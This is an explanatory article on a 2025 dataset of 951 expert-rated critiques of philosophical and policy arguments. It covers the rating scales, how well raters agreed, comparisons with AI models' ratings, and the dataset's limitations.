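When a question has no reliable answer key, a critique can be rated without settling the conclusion, as Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) do in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They reason that although nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is true, people on both sides can often agree that a particular objection to it is serious. Their dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety, which experts rated from 0 to 1 on several scales.

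One text presents an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Two critiques reject the argument for different reasons. The objection in the first is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection in the second is that the second premise supplies the moral content, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the first critique 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength, because the first premise is only a factual claim about what somebody believes, and they gave the second full marks. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9.

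Raters score a critique's strength separately from its correctness. Strength is how far it refutes the claims it attacks, and correctness is the share of its own statements that are true. A critique can have one without the other. If somebody adds three bad arguments to a decisive one, the strength stays the same and the correctness falls. One critique of approval voting points out that voters may still have to think strategically about whether to approve of their second choice. Four experts rated its correctness between 0.96 and 1, but its overall quality at only 0.27 to 0.35, partly because the point isn't central to the case for approval voting. Raters also score centrality, which Cooper and colleagues multiply by strength to measure how much the critique damages the whole position. They use the product because raters often can't agree whether an objection is a strong attack on a minor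 claim or a weak attack on a major one.

The experts tested their agreement on 52 critiques. Before any discussion, their ratings differed from the eventual average by 0.08 to 0.13, on a measure that combines the scales. After seven or eight hours of meetings and some further work, the difference was 0.06 to 0.07. For GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 tests, it was 0.17. People who talk for hours can be expected to converge somewhat, although the raters had instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. More tellingly, they largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was right.

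A few disagreements remained. One was over the argument that a person born without legs is no freer to walk than a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Ratings of this critique's strength ranged from 0.30 to 0.83. Cooper and colleagues attribute the range to differences in how compelling raters found the example, which is close to disagreement about the conclusion itself.

The dataset also depends heavily on one person, since Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and most have no second rating. The model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising the style of a critique without following its argument.
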